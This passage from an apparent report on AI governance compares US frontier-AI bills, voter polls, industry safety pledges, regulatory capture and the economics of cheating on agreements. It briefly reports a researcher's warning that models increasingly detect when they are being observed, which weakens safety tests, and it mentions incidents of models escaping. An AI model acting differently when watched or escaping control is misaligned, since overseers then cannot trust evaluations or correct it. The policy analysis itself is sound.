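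Congress could require more. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, 2026) compares three major proposals that members had produced by early December. All three would apply to the companies that build frontier AI in the United States. They would create a regulator in the Commerce Department to evaluate models, and they would allow the government to block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws.

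| Proposal | What sets it apart | Effect on the reason to race |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (Representative Lori Trahan) | It sets no binding federal safety standards | A company that rushes might still see its model blocked if the regulator finds it dangerous |
| MONITOR Act (Senator Adam Schiff) | Approval before an advanced model's release | Finishing first is worth less if the model isn't safe enough to sell |
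| SAFE AI Act (a draft with one Republican backer) | Government evaluators inside companies; liability for what models do to third parties; possible limits on how fast capabilities grow | All American companies could have to slow down together |

The MONITOR Act doesn't cover models that a company uses for its own research without releasing them. In November, the strongest model Anthropic was using internally scored 186.3 on its capability index, compared with 179.4 for the best one it sold. The SAFE AI Act comes closest to removing the domestic race, because it would put evaluators inside the companies, where they could see unreleased models. But most of its measures would start 18 months after it became law, in the middle of 2028 at the earliest.

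All three proposals also rely on evaluations. Dan Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that models are becoming so good at telling when people are watching them that developers are losing the ability to test how they behave unobserved. A regulator can still block a model that fails a test, but a pass is weaker evidence of safe behaviour than it used to be.

None of the proposals is law, and Trump could veto any that Congress passed. A law could also help abroad. Julian Gewirtz argues in another article for Transformer that the United States has to regulate AI itself before it can persuade China to cooperate.

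### What the polls asked

Polls suggest that many voters would accept slower AI. When Gallup asked about 3,100 American adults in spring 2025 to choose between rules and speed, 80% wanted the government to keep rules for AI safety and data security even if AI then developed more slowly. Roussel and colleagues cite a survey of 2,000 adults for the Future of Life Institute, in which 64% opposed developing superintelligence until it is demonstrably safe.

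A September 2026 poll is more relevant to the dilemma because its wording included the drawback of slowing down. Sixty per cent of respondents wanted the United States to go slower for the sake of safety, "even if that means China gets ahead of us". Hashim and colleagues, who report the poll, don't give its sample size. In another poll they cite, 63% saw at least a moderate risk that AI "will destroy humanity".

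People could answer this way without sacrificing anything, and AI ranked only 22nd among the issues that mattered most to voters, so a politician could ignore the majority's view. Campaign money had begun to matter more. Leading the Future, a fund that started with more than $100 million to discourage AI regulation, reported no new donations in the third quarter of 2026, while funds that support regulation were raising millions. Greg Brockman of OpenAI withdrew a planned $25 million donation to Leading the Future after staff objected.

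### Pledges between companies

Companies can also agree to rules among themselves, and some are planning a Standards Authority for Frontier AI, which doesn't exist yet. If it follows Hassabis's July design, members' models would undergo voluntary testing for up to a month before release. This would delay every member equally and slightly reduce the advantage of skipping safety checks, but it wouldn't slow research.

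The American stockbrokers' body that Hassabis took as his model has power because federal law requires most brokers who deal with the public to join it, so a broker it expels has to find other work. A company that left a voluntary AI authority would lose some goodwill but could keep selling models. The authority could change companies' behaviour much more if Congress made membership compulsory, or if large customers and insurers refused to deal with companies outside it.

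Six countries and ten companies signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security on November 9. The countries include France and Canada, and the companies include OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. They promised outside testing "where appropriate" and shared alerts about serious incidents, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). They set no deadlines and no common limit on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign.

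A company can keep this promise without slowing down, since it can decide for itself when testing is appropriate. The promise also doesn't reassure OpenAI or Anthropic about Google, their largest American rival. The alerts may be useful, because a company that learns how a competitor's model escaped can check its own, but the Paris Call doesn't solve the shopkeepers' problem.

### Would rules entrench the largest companies?

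When Amodei and Altman asked for federal rules in September, David Sacks said that unless their companies slowed down without waiting for them, people would know the request was "just another bid for regulatory capture". He had some reason to be suspicious. Anthropic supports Public First, a political fund that in October gave $3 million to a group backing the congressional campaign of Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53.

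Fixed costs do favour large companies. Alexander estimates OpenAI's testing costs at $25 million. That is less than 0.04% of a year's revenue for Anthropic at its recent rate, but it would be a quarter of the money of a start-up that had raised $100 million.

Legislators usually deal with this by exempting small developers, but Kaplan's finding makes that harder. At $2 per chip-hour, a training run of 10^26 operations costs about $140 million and one of 10^25 costs about $14 million. Lowering the threshold to cover efficient frontier models would therefore also cover smaller companies. SB 53 gets around this by applying its heaviest duties only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A well-funded laboratory without products, such as Sutskever's, would escape those duties, so a good rule would probably also count research spending.

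Limits on speed affect competition differently from testing costs. If the leading companies have to stop at some level of capability, the others can catch up, as dozens of companies do in Plan A. Newcomers lose the chance to overtake the leaders, but customers still have more suppliers than they would after a merger.

A regulator with the power to halt AI could itself become dangerous, as Barnett and Scher (2025) concede about their own plan in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*. They rate the risk that the world gets stuck with bad rulers or values as medium under an off switch and a halt, and as high under a US national project. They rate the risks of war and of losing control of AI as low under the halt and high under the national project. These ratings are the judgements of two people who favour a halt.

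### Would rivals cheat?

Some would probably try to cheat. Whether cheating is worthwhile depends on how likely inspectors are to catch it in time and on how much a secret win is worth. In the prisoner's dilemma from the section on game models, racing alone is worth 4, mutual restraint 3 and a mutual race 1. Suppose inspectors catch a cheat in time with probability p, and both sides then race. Cheating is worth 4(1 − p) + p on average, which is less than 3 when p is above one third. Inspections that missed nearly two cheats in three could therefore keep the agreement going.

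If a secret win is worth 30 instead of 4, because superintelligence would give the winner control of the world, inspectors have to succeed more than 93% of the time. No verification method available in 2026 can guarantee that against a careful government. People who expect a decisive advantage therefore need much better verification than people who expect AI to spread gradually. They also need it sooner, because better algorithms keep reducing the size of project that a government would have to hide.

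Agreements can reduce the need for verification by making cheating less rewarding. If everyone stops well short of superintelligence, a country that cheats has much further to go before it gains a decisive advantage, and inspectors have more time to catch it. Generous access to the permitted AI also helps, since a country that already has most of the benefits gains less by cheating. A single world project would need the same inspections, because a member could build a second project in secret just as easily as a party to a treaty could.

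The problem is much smaller between American companies. Courts can order them to open their records, evaluators can work in their offices, and their employees change jobs often and talk to each other. A company also can't hide 100,000 chips from the cloud provider it rents them from. A law like the SAFE AI Act could therefore start with inspectors and company logs, which are ready now, while engineers build the devices that a treaty with China would need.
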